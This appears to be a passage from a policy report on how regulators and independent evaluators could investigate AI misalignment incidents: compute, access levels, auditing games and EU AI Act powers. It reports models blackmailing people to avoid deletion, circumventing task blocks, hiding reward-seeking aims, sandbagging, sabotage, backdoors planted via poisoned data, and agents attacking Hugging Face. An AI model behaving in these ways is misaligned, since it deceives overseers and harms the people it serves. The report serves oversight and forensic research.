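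An investigator can also train a small model from scratch. Training a model with a billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes 83 GPU-hours and costs about $250. In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 planted documents could give models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters the same hidden trigger. That result makes small experiments on poisoned data more informative than they might seem. Small models are much less useful for studying an agent's failures on long tasks, because they may not be able to do the tasks at all.

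### What public bodies have

The UK is the best equipped of the three governments considered here. Its AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has £66 million a year and priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing. The institute has not published how many GPU-hours it can use. The Budget adds £120 million for the institute, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). It also provides £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). The government has not published a figure for the unit's computing power.

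Isambard-AI, one of the public machines, has about 5,400 GPUs, according to a UK government call for research projects. Hosting the example model would take 32 of them, or 0.6%. Another UK government scheme has 8 million GPU-hours in all, and researchers can apply for between 50,000 and 1.4 million. The smallest grant is 29 times what the 2,995 runs on hosted weights would take. Both versions of the partial training experiment would fit within the range of grants, but a single full training run would use up all 8 million GPU-hours.

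Computing power is of little use without the model, and the UK depends on others for access to it. The US government had blocked testing bodies abroad from using the most advanced American models. The AI minister announced in October that the AI Security Institute had resumed testing them (Infosecurity Magazine, *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*). A government that can block tests before release could presumably also block access after an incident.

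The EU's AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, relies on contractors for technical help. Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* describes a tender worth €9.08 million in six lots, five of which cover particular risks, such as cyberattacks and loss of control. SecureBio (2026) announced in February that a group it belongs to, led by the research organisation FAR.AI, had won the lot on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. These contracts are for assessing risks and building tests. The contractors may end up with staff and software that would help after an incident, but the contracts do not set aside computing power for investigations.

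Europe has large public supercomputers, and the EU and participating member states plan to buy time together on new "AI gigafactories", according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform. The Commission has not published what share of this time, if any, will go to the AI Office's evaluations. The Commission may need less computing power of its own than the UK or the US, because the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets it specify the throughput when it demands access to a general-purpose model.

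The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, has much less money than its British counterpart. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) lists its base budget as $11 million and the request for fiscal year 2027 as $28 million, with no separate figure for computing. Members of the House of Representatives have asked for more money for NIST's AI work (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding*, 2026).

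The Institute for Progress estimates that CAISI would need $84 million a year to do everything the government has assigned to it. The institute budgets computing at 8% of the cost of staff and overheads, and outside contracts at 10%. The computing share of the total is therefore

$$84 \times \frac{0.08}{1.18} \approx \$5.7 \text{ million}.$$

If the $28 million request were divided in the same proportions, about $1.9 million would go to computing. That would pay for either 63 sets of 2,995 runs of a million tokens each or fewer than five log analyses the size of the Hugging Face one, with nothing left for CAISI's ordinary testing. One full training run would use almost the whole budget.

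CAISI can do more with open-weight models, because an investigator can run them on any suitable machine without asking the developer. According to NIST, CAISI evaluated one such model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, in April 2026.

### Who should supply it

The company under investigation can usually supply computing power fastest, because it already has the model running. It also has the original chips and serving software, and the weights never leave its building. The example model needs about 200 billion operations to read a token, so a GPU can read at most 2,000 tokens a second. Matching the 400 million tokens a minute that OpenAI eventually allowed would take about 3,300 GPUs, or 60% of those in Isambard-AI. It would take fewer if much of the text were already in memory.

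A company that supplies the computing power for a replication can watch the tests and learn what the investigator suspects. It can also serve a slightly different version of the model, slow the work down, or decline to help next time. Free credits create a less obvious dependence, and governments are accepting them too. OpenAI and Anthropic are contributing up to £200 million in model credits to the UK's new AI Biosecurity Lab, alongside £100 million of public money. The lab's job is to detect biological threats, but a government that relied on similar credits for incident investigations could lose them when it needed to criticise the company that provided them.

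A public cluster would remove most of that dependence. It suits open-weight models and small training experiments, which don't require anyone to hand over secret weights. For a closed model, the cluster would need a sealed section, since hundreds of other researchers may be using the machine. Time on public clusters is also usually allocated too slowly. Researchers apply to the UK scheme for projects of six or twelve months, but an incident investigator may need 32 GPUs the same afternoon. A government would have to reserve GPUs in advance or have the right to interrupt other work.

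A neutral third party could be a nonprofit evaluator, a university or a commercial data centre. It is hard to find one that is both neutral and large enough, because the biggest cloud companies either develop competing models or have invested in the developers. Security is another concern. METR (2026) reports that an attacker got one of its agents to reveal an API key and, over three weeks, used about $600,000 worth of free credits that a developer had given METR. METR didn't notice the loss as it happened, partly because it was used to seeing odd error messages about usage limits during its own large tests. The attacker used only publicly available models, and a group that held an unreleased model's weights would be a much more tempting target.

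Under any of these arrangements, the regulator can recover the cost from the company. UK financial regulators already do something similar when they make a firm pay for an independent expert's review of its conduct. Cost recovery works best if the regulator sets the budget and hires the investigator, so that the company can't save money by arguing for fewer runs. The regulator also needs its own money to start the tests, because a company could otherwise delay them by disputing the bill.

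| Option | Independence | Security of the weights | Match with the original system | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company supplies it | Weak, unless the investigator controls the tests | Strong, because no new copy leaves | Closest, if the company restores the old version | Fast if it cooperates |
| Public cluster | Strong | Needs a sealed section | Chips and software may differ | Slow without reserved machines |
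| Neutral third party | Depends on its funding and investors | Another copy to protect | Chips and software may differ | Fast only with a contract already in place |
| Someone else supplies it and the company pays | Strong if the regulator sets the budget | Depends on the host | Depends on the host | Slow if the money has to come first |

For a closed model, it is probably best to run the preserved version in the company's own data centre, on dedicated machines. The investigator would choose the tests, check the digests of the weights and keep the results, and the company would pay. A public cluster could analyse copies of the logs with an open-weight model, giving the investigator a second opinion outside the company's control. The regulator should also settle the throughput in advance, because METR and Redwood began with a tenth of the rate they eventually got, and a two-day visit leaves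 little time to negotiate.

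## Levels of access to a model and what each can establish

Besides enough computing power, an investigator needs access to the model and its related records. In practice, this access often doesn't fit the black-box, grey-box and white-box levels in the financial adviser example. Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out that an investigator may have the weights but not the training data, or the logs but not the system prompt. An investigator should therefore request the specific evidence a test needs rather than a level of access.

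| Access | Main tests | Strongest claim they usually support |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Varying the input and counting failures | The service fails in this way, at about this rate, for this kind of request |
| Grey-box | Matching up logs; replay; changing one prompt, document or tool | This document, instruction or setting makes the failure more likely |
| White-box | Activation analysis, weight comparison, training-data attribution, retraining | This part of the training gave the model the tendency |

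### Black-box access

With black-box access, an investigator can save the inputs, outputs, response times and any version name the service reports. The main test is behavioural probing, which means varying the input and counting how often the failure occurs. A regulator looking into the financial adviser could pose as 200 clients who are identical except that half mention an inheritance. If the assistant recommends the fraudulent product to 40 of the 100 who mention one and to 5 of the others, the mention raises the rate by 35 percentage points. This establishes a cause only for the service as a whole, because the same result could come from a poisoned model or from a corrupted document that the assistant retrieves whenever a client mentions money.

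The interface limits how far a tester can probe a model. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted hidden habits in 56 models and compared tools for finding them. Three of their black-box techniques need functions that a chat window doesn't offer. In prefilling, the tester writes the first words of the model's answer and the model continues from there. In user persona sampling, the model writes the user's next message instead of its own reply. In text completion, the model continues raw text outside any conversation.

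Ordinary chat rarely exposed one of the planted habits, which was to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. When the model had to write users' messages, it kept inventing users who worked at Anthropic, and the investigator used that clue to identify the habit in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on two of the models. None of the tools that read the model's internals helped. A regulator that asks a company for API access should therefore specify functions such as having the model write users' messages.

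### Grey-box access

A deployer can compare logged conversations to see what the failures have in common. Suppose the adviser pushed the product in 90 of 300 conversations (30%) where it had retrieved the suspect document, and in 14 of 700 (2%) where it had not. That difference gives the firm strong reason to suspect the document. But the adviser may retrieve it mainly for clients who ask about high returns, and those questions could cause the failure on their own. To find out whether the document contributes, the firm has to rerun the conversations with the document replaced, as in the experiments described earlier.

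Reruns can also test why a model did something alarming. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on model forensics, lists ten cases in which a closer look suggested a more innocent explanation than the first one. In one, Claude Opus 4.1 blackmailed people in a test where it faced deletion, which looked like self-preservation. When researchers removed an instruction telling the model to consider what the situation implied for its ability to pursue its goals, the rate of blackmail fell from 86% to 18%.

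The post's longest example concerns Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model. Its task was to save a small change to a software library, but old errors in the code blocked it. In 13% of runs the model found a way round the block without fixing the errors, against its instructions. The investigators tested two innocent explanations and one sinister one:

- If the model was avoiding work, it should cheat less when there were fewer errors to fix. It did.
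- If it had misunderstood the task, it should sometimes recommend skipping the errors when asked about the case as an outsider. It never did.
- If it knew it was doing wrong and wanted to hide it, it should prefer a narrow review of its work after cheating. It showed no such preference.

They concluded that the model was lazy and found no substantial evidence of anything worse. They admit that it may have recognised the last test or misunderstood it.

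All this requires the transcript, a snapshot of the files and the means to run the model, but not reading the weights. Grey-box tests can't establish where the tendency came from, which a provider needs to know to be confident of removing it from the next version.

### White-box tests

Activation analysis looks at what happens inside the model while it works. For each token, every layer of the model computes a long list of numbers called activations. An investigator can record them while the model gives honest answers and while it gives deceptive ones, and then fit a simple formula, called a probe, that separates the two groups:

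$$s = w \cdot a + b.$$

Here $a$ is the list of activations, and $w$ and $b$ are numbers chosen to make the score $s$ high for the deceptive answers. A high score during the failure suggests that the model was in a similar state, but the failure may only have shared some other feature with the deceptive examples, such as their topic. A sparse autoencoder breaks activations into thousands of separate features, only a few of which are active at a time, and researchers try to label each one. An investigator can also add a chosen pattern to the activations and check whether the behaviour changes. This method, called steering, gives better causal evidence than a probe because the investigator changes the activations instead of only reading them.

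Weight comparison starts from a version of the model that the investigator trusts. Subtracting its weights from those of the suspect version gives

$$\Delta W = W_{\text{suspect}} - W_{\text{trusted}}.$$

Where the difference is zero, the weights are unchanged. Unexpected differences can expose tampering or an update missing from the change log. But an investigator can't interpret a change of 0.002 in a single weight, and ordinary fine-tuning also changes weights. The investigator can learn more by restoring the old weights one group of layers at a time and rerunning the failing prompt after each step. If restoring a group makes the failure disappear, that group contributed to it.

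Training-data attribution tries to find the examples that taught the model the behaviour. In training, each example adjusts the weights so as to lower the model's penalty, or loss, on that example. Let $g_z$ list how the loss on example $z$ changes with each weight, and let $g_h$ be the same list for the harmful answer. A training step of size $\eta$ on $z$ then changes the loss on the harmful answer by about

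$$-\eta\,(g_h \cdot g_z).$$

If the product is positive, training on the example made the harmful answer more likely. In a model with only two weights and $g_h = (2, -1)$, an example with $g_z = (3, 1)$ gives a product of 5, so training on it made the harmful answer more likely. An example with $g_z = (-1, 2)$ gives −4, so training on it made that answer less likely. In a real model the lists have billions of entries and the training set may hold billions of examples, so investigators have to approximate the calculation. An honest article about investments can rank above a planted one because its wording is similar to the harmful answer's.

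Providers have some simpler options, such as searching the training data by meaning, much as a search engine would. If the records are incomplete, a membership inference test checks whether the model predicts the text of a particular document unusually well, which suggests that the document was in its training data. Other tests look for a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a planted phrase.

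None of these methods has much of a track record as evidence. *FALC* (2026), which sets out a research agenda for AI forensics, notes that nobody has yet evaluated the forensic value of methods for explaining a model's outputs. The strongest white-box evidence probably comes from using attribution to identify training data that may have caused the failure, then retraining the model without it. This retraining takes little compute if the data was used for fine-tuning.

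### What auditing games have found

Researchers measure the value of access with auditing games, in which one team plants a behaviour in a model and another tries to discover it. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to seek high scores from the automated graders used in training, even by exploiting their errors, and to conceal this aim. Four teams then investigated the model without being told the aim. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found it, while the fourth, which could only query the model, did not. With only four teams, differences in skill or luck could also explain the result.

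Anthropic researchers later gave the same puzzle to AI agents, which can repeat it as often as needed. According to *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a single agent solved it in 13% of attempts. The rate rose to 42% when many agents worked in parallel and pooled their findings. Tools for reading the model's internals and a tool for searching the training data were both key to solving it, which supports the earlier result. The researchers had developed the agents on this puzzle, so the success rates may overstate the agents' ability.

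In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri and colleagues gave their 56 models to an AI investigator running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and let it make ten guesses about each hidden behavior.

| What the investigator had | Runs that found the habit |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat and one of the three black-box techniques | 34.5–35.0% |
| The same, with a helper model writing many varied prompts | 51.6–58.0% |
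| Chat and steering towards honesty (white-box) | 22.3% |

White-box tools helped most on the easiest group of models, where they raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with stronger training against confessing, they lowered the average by about four points. Steering did particularly badly because steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, which sent the investigator after false leads that a better investigator might have ignored. The benchmark offered no way to search the training data, so its disappointing results apply to reading activations, not to white-box access in general.

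Deeper access helped only a little in a game run by the UK AI Security Institute. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) asked a team to find which of five models were sandbagging, or deliberately doing worse on tests than they could. The team had 160 person-hours and could read the models' activations, but it judged only one model correctly. It missed one of the two sandbaggers and wrongly flagged all three honest models. Random guessing would have got 2.5 right on average. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, the team judged two correctly. Training on a single correct answer restored every sandbagger's hidden ability, but it also improved some of the honest models, so the two kinds were hard to tell apart. Investigators should still ask for permission to fine-tune a copy, because that was the most effective method Taylor and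 colleagues tried.

Behaviour alone is sometimes enough to identify a saboteur. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), an automated tool produced about 2,100 test transcripts of five models, three of which the researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic's work. A human auditor used the transcripts to classify all five models correctly within two hours. The tool's own summary flagged only one saboteur, because it averaged over thousands of transcripts and lost the few damning ones. The saboteurs did not hide their behaviour, so a subtler one might well have passed the audit.

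Incident investigators usually have an advantage over the players in these games because they already know what went wrong. But they have to find the cause, which most of the games barely test. On this evidence, searchable training data and permission to train a copy of the model seem more worth negotiating for than activations alone.

### METR's proposal for investigations

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, METR published *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*. It had documented 44 incidents at major developers by then, and it wants companies to log such cases systematically and investigate the worst in depth. Independent researchers should lead these investigations or at least review them closely. As The Decoder summarises the proposal, they would need:

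- the means to run every model involved and to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations;
- complete transcripts, or the environments in which the incidents happened;
- interviews with staff;
- AI classifiers that search the training data, for example to count how often similar incidents occurred in training.

For the most thorough investigations, METR would add ablations, in which the developer trains a model without part of the data to see whether the behaviour changes. A full investigation could take weeks or months, so METR suggests doing narrower ones early to establish the basic facts. In the Hugging Face case, METR got transcripts and interviews, but not the main model or the training data.

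Interviews help investigators find records that outsiders don't know to request. Searching the training data is an attractive compromise because investigators can learn how common a behaviour was without taking any data away. They still need to check the count by hand. If a classifier wrongly flags one in 1,000 of ten million training runs, it raises 10,000 false alarms. If only 1,000 runs contain the behaviour, at least ten of every eleven flags are wrong.

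### Embedded assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

The terms on which outsiders work inside AI companies changed considerably in 2026. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published.

In October Anthropic gave six METR employees laptops, office space and access to internal systems. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* describes this access as broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. METR can publish on risks and incidents without approval. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, METR can also describe what kind of material Anthropic has removed and say whether it agrees with the removal. METR is the only evaluator on these terms. Evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers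 need permission to publish.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised similar access in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four assessors, each with its own assignment:

- METR will study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards successful behaviour.
- Apollo Research, a safety lab, will look for signs that models undermine their developers' control. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) puts its team at six people for four months.
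- Transluce, a research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- Goodfire, which specialises in reading models' internals, will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

The table compares the two arrangements.

| | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
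| Systems | Much the same tools as Anthropic's risk assessors | Checkpoints, source code and training data, as each assignment requires |
| Staff | Anthropic encourages them to talk to METR as they would to colleagues | Apollo can talk freely only to pre-approved employees |
| Publication | No prior approval | Independent, but OpenAI can request a delay |
| Redaction | Customer data, legally privileged material and some details of architecture | Confidential information |
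| Explaining the limits | METR can comment on redactions | Apollo can describe the conditions and limits of its work |

The list of materials OpenAI will open, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, is generous and includes several things METR lacked in the summer. But Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme but argues that it falls short of Altman's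 promise.

The restriction on conversations is a serious limitation for an incident investigation. An employee who knows that colleagues ignored a warning, as some did before the Hugging Face attack, may hesitate to tell an assessor if the company must join the conversation first.

Anthropic's terms have weaknesses too. In November METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, saying it could help other developers advance faster. METR reached its own conclusion, but readers can't check the best evidence for it. Both arrangements are also voluntary, so a company could end one when an incident made it inconvenient.

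### Access without handing over the weights

Investigators rarely need their own copy of a model. The simplest alternative is to read the company's documents and question its staff. In 2025, METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, relying partly on unredacted internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. This approach is quick and exposes few secrets, but the company chooses which documents investigators see.

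A restricted research interface lets outsiders test the model over a network connection while the weights stay with the company. In June OpenAI gave METR an API for GPT-5.6 Sol that showed the raw chain of thought, and a second version with its safeguards removed. A fuller interface could also let investigators read activations or fine-tune a copy. But the company can see every query.

On-site work allows the most thorough investigation, because investigators can follow a lead from a log to the source code to the engineer who wrote it. In separate three-week exercises at Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026, METR staff tested the systems each company uses to monitor its own agents and found previously unknown vulnerabilities at both. A Redwood Research employee joined the OpenAI exercise. However, on-site work is expensive, and the company can watch the investigators and withdraw their access.

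Secure enclaves could hide each side's secrets from the other. They use the same kind of sealed hardware as version attestation:

1. The company and the investigator agree on a program that will run the tests and on what it may output.
2. The company sends encrypted weights to the sealed area, and the investigator sends encrypted test questions.
3. The hardware signs a statement of which program is running, and both sides check it before releasing their keys.
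4. The program runs the tests, and only the agreed results leave the sealed area.

This method hides the investigator's questions from the company and the model's weights from the investigator. But both have to trust the chip maker, and the largest models need many chips that all support the method. The two sides also have to agree on the program in advance, which suits a fixed set of tests better than an investigation that changes direction from day to day.

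With any of these arrangements, a limit on outgoing data is a cheap safeguard. At one gigabyte a day, it would take 2,000 days to smuggle out the two terabytes of the trillion-parameter model used as an example earlier. The limit would also constrain honest work. If that model had 100 layers with 16,000 activations each, at two bytes per number, one token would produce

$$100 \times 16{,}000 \times 2 = 3.2 \text{ million bytes}.$$

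A prompt of 1,000 tokens would use up more than three days' allowance. Investigators would therefore have to analyse activations inside the company's systems and export only the scores.

### Trade secrets, theft and personal data

An investigator studying a failure closely will learn things that competitors would pay for, such as how the developer trained the model. Confidentiality agreements and waiting periods before assessors can join a rival reduce the risk of this information reaching competitors, and OpenAI's rules for assessors include such periods. Investigators can also use confidential evidence without publishing it, as METR did at Anthropic, but the public then has to trust them. A company should at least have to state what kind of information it has removed and why, and let the investigator say whether the removal changes the conclusions.

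The risk of theft is a better argument against sharing, and an incident at METR supports it. METR traced the theft of its API key in March 2026 to an AI-written app that a researcher had put on a personal cloud server. A flaw in the app had silently switched off its login check.

The second case was more worrying. In May, hackers who may have wanted access to unreleased models tried stolen passwords, probed METR's public services and sent its staff phishing messages. At about the same time, a bug in METR's public website for transcripts could have exposed unpublished test results, which accidentally included data from sensitive models. An outside security researcher found and reported the bug. The hackers had also probed that part of the site, but METR found no evidence that they had discovered the bug.

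METR has since hired a head of security, separated its public websites from its internal systems and set up alerts for unusual spending. But a small organisation that works with several AI companies will remain an appealing target, because one break-in could expose material from all of them. That is a good reason to keep weights and raw transcripts on each company's premises and have investigators work there, but not to refuse them access. No attacker in either case obtained METR's most sensitive material, as far as it can tell, and METR held none of the companies' weights for them to steal.

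Personal data is harder to work around, because a conversation investigators need to explain a failure may also contain someone's medical history. Investigators can leave such logs where they are stored, have a model search them, and read only the relevant passages. Anthropic has the right to redact customer data from the published report, but METR's staff may still see the original. The problem is much smaller for failures in internal tests, such as the attack on Hugging Face, because agents wrote most of the text.

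## Powers of European Union authorities to obtain evidence

Unlike outside assessors, public authorities in the EU can demand evidence and fine a company that refuses. But their powers under the AI Act exist mainly to check whether companies have followed the Act, not to find out why something went wrong. The NTSB can investigate a crash in which nobody broke a rule, whereas an EU authority usually has to connect its request to a duty that the company may have breached. The exception is that the European Commission can investigate the risks of the most advanced general-purpose models without alleging a breach.

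National market surveillance authorities supervise most high-risk systems, such as hiring and credit-scoring software. The Commission supervises general-purpose models through its AI Office. In July 2026, amendments reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) also put the AI Office in charge of most systems that a company builds on its own model, such as a developer's chatbot, and of AI systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine.

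| | High-risk systems | General-purpose models | Systems built on the company's own model or part of a very large platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | National | Commission | AI Office |
| Records | Documentation, logs and datasets | Documentation, and other information needed to check compliance | The same as a national authority |
| Code and model | Source code, under two conditions | The model, including code and weights | Source code under the same conditions, plus access to the system and explanations of it |
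| Entering premises | Yes | No express power | Yes, within the EU |
| Ordering a company to keep data | No express power | No express power | Yes |

### When the powers start

The Digital Omnibus amendments postponed the rules for high-risk systems but not the Commission's powers over models. The dates below come from the amended text and the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

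| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's powers over providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2027 | Full compliance for general-purpose models released before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for the high-risk uses in Annex III, such as hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk systems in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Compliance for older high-risk systems meant for public authorities |

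The articles on incident reports and national authorities' access already formally apply. But the rules defining high-risk systems do not start until December 2027, so the parts of those articles that concern such systems apply to almost no systems until then. National authorities can meanwhile investigate banned practices and breaches of the transparency rules. When the amendments passed, several member states had not yet appointed the authorities they need.

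Many older systems will stay outside the high-risk rules even after 2027. A system already on the market when the rules start has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. According to the recitals to the amendments, a single unit sold before the deadline exempts every later unit of the same type and model. If a software company sells the first copy of a hiring tool in November 2027, it can sell that tool for years without keeping the logs an investigator would want. The Act does not settle whether replacing the language model inside the tool counts as a significant change. An authority would probably argue that it does, because the model produces the tool's scores.

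### Documents, datasets and source code

Article 21 requires the provider of a high-risk system, on a reasoned request from an authority, to supply the documents that demonstrate the system's compliance and give access to any automatic logs it controls. Future of Life Institute's *Article 74* shows that national authorities also have a right of "full access" to the documentation and the training, validation and testing datasets, remotely where appropriate, when they need them for their work. Most outside investigators of AI failures have had less access. But a company that builds on a rented model can hand over only its own data, such as fine-tuning examples and test cases, and not the data used to train the original model.

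An authority can demand source code only if it meets both of these conditions:

- It needs the code to assess whether the system meets the Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems, which cover matters such as data quality, logging, accuracy and human oversight.
- It has exhausted tests and audits based on the provider's data and documentation, or these have proved insufficient.

An investigator therefore can't begin with the scaffold's code, even when a fault there is the most likely explanation. DIGITALEUROPE, an industry association, wanted the source-code provisions removed (*Digital simplification package AI*, 2025), but the legislators kept them.

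National authorities' power to obtain weights is less clear. Article 74 mentions source code, and weights are not code that a programmer writes. The Act's rules for certification bodies name trained models and their parameters separately. A provider could argue that the legislators would have done the same in Article 74 if they had meant to include weights. The authority could reply that general EU product law entitles it to technical data about a product, including embedded software.

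That general law, Regulation 2019/1020, also lets authorities acquire a product under a cover identity, test it and reverse-engineer it. This power suits AI unusually well, and Article 74 of the AI Act lets authorities use it remotely. For example, an authority could open an ordinary customer account, submit pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's sex, and compare the number of rejections for each sex. The provider would not know about the test, so it could not prepare a version that behaves better for the inspector.

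### Reports of serious incidents

A national authority will often first hear about a failure from the provider. According to Future of Life Institute's *Article 73*, the provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident as soon as it has established that the system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it. The deadline is normally 15 days after the provider learns of the incident. It is 10 days if someone has died, and two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement" (broadly, a breach that harms people's collective interests in several member states).

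The provider can send an incomplete report first, which is useful because establishing the cause may take months. It must also investigate without delay, but it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that affects the evidence. The authority has seven days from receiving the report to take appropriate measures.

Deployers must tell the provider "immediately". The European Commission (2025) published draft guidance in September 2025 that defines this as within 24 hours, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). The Commission had not published the final guidance by July 2026. In sectors that already have equivalent reporting rules, such as financial services, providers report under the AI Act only when the incident breaches fundamental rights. If a banking agent wrongly moves money, the incident might therefore appear in a financial regulator's files but not in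 the AI authority's.

### A hiring system that discriminates

Suppose a retailer in Lyon uses a new hiring tool from a Dutch software company, which built it on an American company's model. On 1 March 2028 the retailer notices that the tool has been ranking women with career breaks far below similar men. The retailer tells the software company the next day. If the 15-day limit applies, the software company can report as late as 17 March, and the authority can take until 24 March to act.

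If the American supplier deletes its logs after 30 days, by then it will have none from before 23 February, a week before the retailer noticed the problem. The retailer and the software company should still have the logs the Act requires them to keep for at least six months, but those logs do not have to include the full text the model received. If the tool has harmed applicants in enough countries to count as a widespread infringement, the software company has only two days to report, and the authority could act by 11 March.

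The authority can get the software company's prompts, test data and documentation, and it can run its own tests on the tool. This could be enough to show that the tool discriminates and that, for example, an instruction to favour "continuous experience" made the discrimination worse. If the instruction explains only part of the effect, the authority has to look at the model. The model's supplier is not the provider of the hiring system, so Article 21 does not apply to it. Under Article 75(3), a national authority that has exhausted other ways to get information about the model can ask the AI Office to enforce access to it. The AI Office then has up to 30 days to pass on whatever it considers relevant. If it took the full 30 days and nobody had told the supplier to stop deleting logs, the supplier would have none left from before the complaint.

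The Digital Omnibus somewhat strengthens the software company's own position. The company's written agreement with the supplier must now specify the information, technical access and other help it needs to comply with the Act, and the amendments expressly mention AI models. Breaching this duty can lead to a fine. The software company should use the agreement to secure version identifiers and a promise to suspend deletion after an incident, neither of which the Act explicitly mentions.

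If the American company had built the hiring tool itself, the AI Office would supervise the tool. Its officials could enter the company's European offices, copy records, seal rooms and question staff. They could also order the company to keep all relevant data, even before opening a formal investigation. The powers are therefore stronger when one company makes both the model and the product than when a tool is built on another company's model, where evidence is harder to get.

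Until December 2027, and for older tools after that, investigators must rely mostly on other laws. Data protection authorities can already demand access to personal data and to a company's premises. Equality bodies can ask the AI authority for documents that companies keep under the AI Act, and they still have any direct powers that discrimination law gives them.

### Questions and access for general-purpose models

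For general-purpose models, the Commission can start by asking the provider for the documentation that the Act requires and any additional information it needs to assess compliance (European Commission, *Article 91*). That could include test transcripts or a list of model versions. The request must state its purpose and set a deadline. A provider that fails to answer, or gives misleading information, risks a fine.

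The AI Office faces stricter conditions when it tests the model itself. The European Commission's *Article 92* requires it to consult the board of member state representatives and limits the grounds for an evaluation to two. The office may assess compliance if the information it gathered under Article 91 is insufficient, or investigate EU-wide risks from a model "with systemic risk", the Act's term for the most capable models, particularly after an alert from its scientific panel. A model falls into this class by default if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations, slightly fewer than for the trillion-parameter model used earlier to estimate costs.

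Article 92 mentions only APIs and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The European Commission set out the details in a long list in Article 2 of Implementing Regulation 2026/1755.

| What the Commission can demand | How an investigator could use it |
|---|---|
| APIs | Run the model thousands of times and count failures |
| Internal access | Use versions or functions that customers don't get |
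| Source code | Check the filters and the software that serves the model |
| Weights | Read activations, compare versions or fine-tune a copy |
| Hosting infrastructure | Check which version is running, and on which chips |
| Inspecting and changing the system's state during a run | Stop an agent before the harmful step, change one thing and continue |
| All levels of access that employees have | Use the same internal tools as the developer's own researchers |

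The regulation does not define these terms, so the table lists the uses that the wording seems to allow. The access must suit the aims of the evaluation, and the Commission must specify it in a decision. The Commission may also set a minimum speed for how quickly the model responds (latency) and how much text it can process in a given time (throughput). In its first decision, it could require the rate that outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack got only on their third visit.

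Providers must also remove constraints that would "materially impede" the evaluation. A safety filter that blocked discussion of attack code would probably be such a constraint if the Commission were investigating a cyberattack.

The Commission can require the provider to switch off any logging of the Commission's access, to the extent needed to protect the evaluation. This keeps the provider from learning what the investigators suspect. The draft described in Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* would have let the Commission require providers to "disable and remove" such logging, but the final text has only "disable". The Commission will need to keep a full record of its tests, because a provider facing a fine will want to check them and may have no copy on its own servers.

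The list of access in Article 2 does not mention training data, old checkpoints or retired versions. The Commission could request training data as information under Article 91 if it needed them to assess compliance. It could argue that a retired version is still the model concerned, but these articles do not oblige the provider to have kept one. They also do not allow the Commission to summon staff for interviews. As a partial substitute, employees can report breaches securely through the AI Office's whistleblower tool, described in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Companies that build on another company's model can complain about their supplier through a separate channel.

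### Experts, interim measures and fines

The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out an evaluation, from its scientific panel or through an open call. It has to consider any shared ownership, staff or resources, and any contracts over at least the previous 12 months, with the provider concerned or any other provider. This could cause problems because METR and the other evaluators with the most experience inside AI companies have such ties. The regulation does not automatically bar them, but a company that disliked a proposed expert could formally raise those ties.

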